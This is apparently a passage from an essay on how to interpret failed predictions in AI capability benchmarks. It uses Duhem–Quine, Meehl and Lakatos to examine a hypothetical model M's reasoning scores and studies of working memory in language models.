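Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. A theory yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the whole set is false, but logic doesn't identify which one. Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, writes the set out as

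(T + At + Ai + Cp + Cn) → (if O1, then O2)

where O1 and O2 are observations, such as high scores on two tests. For P2, the other terms are:

- T, the theory: general reasoning and factual recall are distinct and only weakly related.
- At, assumptions about related constructs: puzzles and planning draw on the same reasoning.
- Ai, assumptions about the instruments: offering four options doesn't affect which models do well.
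- Cp, all else being equal: nothing else, such as shared training data, connects the tests.
- Cn, the conditions: the evaluator ran the tests as described.

M's low score on six-step puzzles came from a fault in Cn, because the software had cut off some answers.

### Whether to suspect the benchmark first

Logic alone can't determine which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, but probabilities can help. Suppose the evaluator was 80% confident in the network and 70% confident that format doesn't matter, and P2 passes if both are true and fails otherwise. If the two assumptions are independent, P2 had a 56% chance of passing. After it fails, confidence in the network drops from 80% to 55%, and confidence in the format assumption drops further, from 70% to 32%, because it was less certain to begin with.

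Freiesleben gives similar advice for language models. He takes three possible responses to a conflict from the psychologist Leonard Simms: doubting the measure, the theory or some combination of the two. He thinks machine learning researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because they are only beginning to develop rigorous ways to validate benchmarks. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro support this view.

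But an evaluator who blames the benchmark for every failed prediction will never discover errors in the network. Evaluators with this habit also tend to look for faults only in tests whose results disappoint them. R1's agreement with R2 in P1 could be as misleading as its agreement with K1.

Repeated failures are also a reason to doubt the network rather than the tests. Suppose P2 fails with three separate sets of tests, each with an independent 30% chance of being faulty. The network can be true only if all three sets were faulty, so the evaluator's confidence in it falls from 80% to about 10%. If all the sets use four-option questions, however, their faults are not independent, and the third failure adds little evidence beyond the first.

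The theory may also be poorly supported. Freiesleben starts from CHC theory, which describes human cognitive abilities, and he calls its transfer to language models a non-trivial assumption. If evaluators have checked their benchmark carefully but have not tested the theory they borrowed, they should probably doubt the theory first.

### Meehl's standard for revisions

Whichever part the developer revises, someone has to decide whether the revision is an improvement or an excuse. Meehl builds on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished a theory's hard core from a "protective belt" of less central assumptions. Meehl thinks scientists may reasonably defend the core by changing the belt, but only under two conditions.

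A theory is worth saving after a failed prediction only if it has already predicted things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false. Correctly forecasting that it will rain some time next April gives a theory almost no support, while correctly forecasting which five days it will rain gives it a lot. A precise prediction can support a theory even if it is slightly off.

A revision must lead to new predictions that pass new tests, and it should draw on ideas already in the theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune there. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. Both proposals were reasonable responses to a failed prediction, and astronomers could tell which was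 right only by searching for the planets.

Positive correlations rarely give a theory much support. Meehl describes a "crud factor", the tendency of everything in psychology to correlate with everything else to some extent. When he and David Lykken tested every pair of variables in one large dataset, 92% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship. Capability benchmarks have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. Meehl had earlier complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that theories in "soft" psychology tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, and fade away when people lose interest.

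Philosophers dispute parts of this standard. *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) argues that scientists call a hypothesis "ad hoc" on aesthetic grounds, and that later data can reverse the judgement. This is a fair objection to rejecting a revision without testing it, but an evaluator can run the new test without settling whether the revision was ad hoc. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, notes some historical evidence against giving successful predictions more weight than facts scientists already knew. For benchmarks, the important question is probably whether the developer used the data to construct the revision, so old results that the developer had never seen could test it as well as new ones.

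### High reasoning scores and low working-memory scores

Based on CHC theory, Freiesleben expects reasoning and working memory to correlate, but some studies of real models report very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores. One of his sources, "A Definition of AGI", reports that GPT-5 got 7 of 10 points for reasoning and 4 for working memory.

A correlation across test-takers allows any one of them to have uneven scores, so the conflict is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 had 0 points for reasoning and 2 for working memory, so both scores rose from one model to the next, as we would expect from a positive correlation. The difference in level between the two scores is still puzzling, because a person with such a poor working memory would usually struggle with reasoning problems that have many parts.

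The prediction may have failed because of the memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues define working memory broadly enough to include remembering voices, navigating a space and answering questions about long videos. A model can lose many points on these tasks and still keep track of a written argument easily.

Researchers who test working memory with text alone often use the n-back task, in which the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) calls it arguably the gold standard for people, whose performance typically drops sharply at *n* = 3, and hypothesises that language models also have a limited capacity. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that some models were doing a different task. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B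 named the correct earlier letter only 9% of the time, because it kept comparing each letter with the one immediately before. GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and then drift from the task. Llama 3.1 70B named the correct letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% at 10-back, which rose to 72% after it saw worked examples of the easier versions.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain everything, however. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters and showed them the correct answers to earlier items, so that their mistakes couldn't affect later answers. The wrong rule fitted their answers best in only 14 of 90 cases, but performance still fell steeply as *n* rose. At 2-back, the models typically reported false matches for 79% of "lures", letters that had appeared one place too early or too late, but for only 4%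 of other non-matching letters.

Gong then examined the models' activations. A simple classifier could use them to distinguish true matches from lures almost perfectly at 2-back, although the models' own answers barely distinguished the two. Partly erasing the identity of irrelevant letters improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*, while sharpening the models' attention hardly helped. So these models had the information, but other letters interfered with its use. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports a similar weakness on a different memory task in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that the weakness is specific to the n-back task.

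Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, object that n-back tests let a model look the letter up in its input. They test whether a model can hold something it hasn't written down. In one experiment, they told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asked, in separate trials, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had chosen a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 1. For most of the 17 models, the sum was close to 0.

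A model could get a perfect sum on Huang and colleagues' test without holding anything in memory, by saying "yes" only to 7. In another experiment, GPT-4o had to answer up to 250 questions about an object it had secretly chosen, and it avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of trials. When the researchers named the object at each step and supplied the rankings needed to answer, the rate rose only to 27.5%. They interpret the improvement as confirmation that holding the object in memory is the main bottleneck, but most of the failures remained when the model no longer had to remember it.

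The second explanation is that the human theory doesn't transfer to models. People must hold intermediate results in mind, whereas a model can write them down and read them again, so a weak working memory might do little harm to its reasoning. But Gong finds that the models' errors resemble those predicted by some theories of human working memory, in which remembered items compete when a person tries to use one. Part of the human theory may therefore transfer even if the link between working memory and reasoning doesn't.

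The third is that GPT-5's reasoning score has the wrong name. GPT-5 did well on deduction and planning but scored zero on adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together, so one very low part pulls down the whole. This reduces the 70% to 19% with weights and to 5% without them. These figures are less precise than they look, because a true zero would make the product zero and the result depends on the small number used instead. The unweighted 5% implies a replacement of roughly a millionth, while 1% would give about 35%. The zero still matters, because adaptation requires tracking earlier attempts and may depend heavily on memory. A narrower name, such as "deduction and planning from stated information", might remove the conflict.

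### A test that would separate the explanations

An evaluator could give the same models two text-only memory tests, after checking that they understand each one. The models would also solve deduction problems with few or many irrelevant facts, and problems that require them to infer an unstated rule. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Memory tests | Deduction with many irrelevant facts | Inferring unstated rules |
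|---|---|---|---|
| Poor memory test | Scores rise to match reasoning | Little harm | High scores |
| Human theory doesn't transfer | Scores stay low, and the two tests agree | Little harm, even to models with poor memory | High scores, even with poor memory |
| Misnamed reasoning score | Scores stay low, and the two tests agree | Most harm to models with poor memory | Low scores, especially with poor memory |

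Researchers could run the deduction problems with and without written working to see whether writing makes up for poor memory. For open models, they could also use a version of Gong's intervention to erase irrelevant facts inside the model. If this improved deduction as well as n-back performance, the same kind of interference would be limiting both.

For now, the memory test deserves the most suspicion. The GPT-5 score mixes several senses with text, and some models misunderstood the n-back task. Given Gong's result, fixing the test probably won't remove the whole gap. But neither Gong nor Hu and Lewis measured reasoning in the models they tested, so their results can't show how memory and reasoning are related.

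### What common failures allow

Other conflicts also have typical causes and sensible next checks. The last column assumes that the answer key and scoring are sound.

| Failure | Likely causes | Next check | Strongest claim still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests of one construct barely correlate | Noisy scores, models too alike, or a construct with separate parts | Estimate reliability and test a wider range of models | The model does well on each task separately |
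| Tests with the same format agree better than tests of the same construct | Method effect | Give the same items in another format | The model does well on this task in this format |
| Tests of different constructs agree as well as tests of the same one | General factor, shared scale, or constructs that aren't distinct | Control for the other construct and use less varied models | The model does well on capability tests generally, if it took several |
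| The score adds nothing to a simpler predictor | Overlap between the tests, or a noisy criterion | Correct all the correlations for noise, then collect more data | The score predicts the outcome about as well as its simple correlation suggests |
| Accuracy drops on rewritten items | Contamination, or harder rewrites | Compare the drop with that of an uncontaminated model | The accuracy on the rewritten items |
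| Accuracy collapses on longer problems | Accumulated errors, output limits, or impossible items | Read the transcripts and verify that solutions exist | The model solves problems up to the length where it succeeded |
| A lead vanishes after equal preparation | Better preparation for the test | Train on one task and test on another | The model is better at this task as released |
| People with the model do no better than people without it | Poor communication, or a test that leaves out part of the job | Study how people and the model work together | The model can do the task alone from a full description |

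### Starting from the claim

The claims in the last column are narrower than the ones that failed. Salaudeen and colleagues give a method for deciding what evidence such claims need. An evaluator first states the claim and decides whether it concerns something directly measurable or a construct. The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark measured the same thing. If it didn't, the evaluator asks whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct.

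In the mathematical-olympiad example, the narrowest claim is that a system will solve additional Olympiad problems. The evaluator needs evidence that the test covered the relevant kinds of problem and that the result holds in other settings. A claim about textbook linear algebra questions also needs evidence that systems with higher Olympiad scores do better on those questions. If nobody can obtain that evidence, the evaluator has to argue from Olympiad scores to mathematical reasoning, and from mathematical reasoning to linear algebra, which requires a nomological network connecting them. To claim that a system has human-expert mathematical reasoning, the evaluator must show that the test reflects the parts of that reasoning, and that its results agree with those of other reasoning tests and differ from those of tests of something else, such as memorisation. The evaluator should also consider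 what people will do if they believe the claim.

Even the modest inference from Olympiad scores to skill in linear algebra needs checking, because the competition is for secondary-school students and its problems don't require linear algebra. A system could be very good at Olympiad inequalities and still make mistakes with matrices. An evaluator who followed the framework would find this by comparing the system's results on Olympiad problems and linear algebra problems.

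The framework specifies the kinds of evidence required, but evaluators must judge how much is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stricter standards where errors could do more harm, so the same evidence might justify using a model for puzzle games but not for medical triage. The broadest claims require an explicit nomological network, but Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators still lack one for AI constructs.

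Narrowing a claim adds no new predictions, so it isn't progress by Meehl's standard for theories. It is still the right response when a developer's evidence supports only the narrower claim.

### The verdict on M

R1's four-option format probably explains why R1 correlates more strongly with K1 than with R2, and M's developer might try to save the original claim by blaming the format. But format can't explain why R1 and K2, which share neither format nor construct, correlate at 0.58 when the network predicted 0.19. The network needs revising too, most obviously by adding a general factor that affects all four tests.

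The successful predictions give the developer little justification for a rescue. R1 and R2 correlated at 0.62, close to the predicted 0.64, but a guess of 0.73, the typical correlation between Epoch's benchmarks, would also have been close. P4 was a riskier prediction, but it concerned only logic puzzles.

M's score supports the claim that the version of M released on 1 March, with one attempt and no outside tools, chooses the right answer to about 85% of four-option logic puzzles like those in R1. The developer can add, from P4, that M's accuracy falls as puzzles require more inference steps and hardly changes when the names change.

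The score doesn't support the claim that M has strong general reasoning. M may have it, but R1 hasn't been shown to measure reasoning separately from factual knowledge and skill at multiple-choice questions. The score also doesn't justify buying M to draw up staff rotas.

The most useful next study would run the same 40 models on R1's puzzles without the answer options. If the revised network is right, scores on this version should correlate with K1 at about 0.58, down from 0.78, and with R2 at about 0.83, up from 0.62. The developer should record both predictions before running the study. With 40 independent models, the predicted fall in the correlation with K1 is roughly two standard errors, so the study has a fair chance of detecting it.

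Success would support the format explanation, but it would not restore the original claim. The same rough estimates imply that the written puzzles will correlate at about 0.76 with K2, the written test of facts, and with 40 models the difference between 0.83 and 0.76 is only about one standard error. The developer would have a reason to revive the claim about general reasoning only if the written puzzles correlated much more strongly with planning than with factual recall, and the result held in a second set of models.
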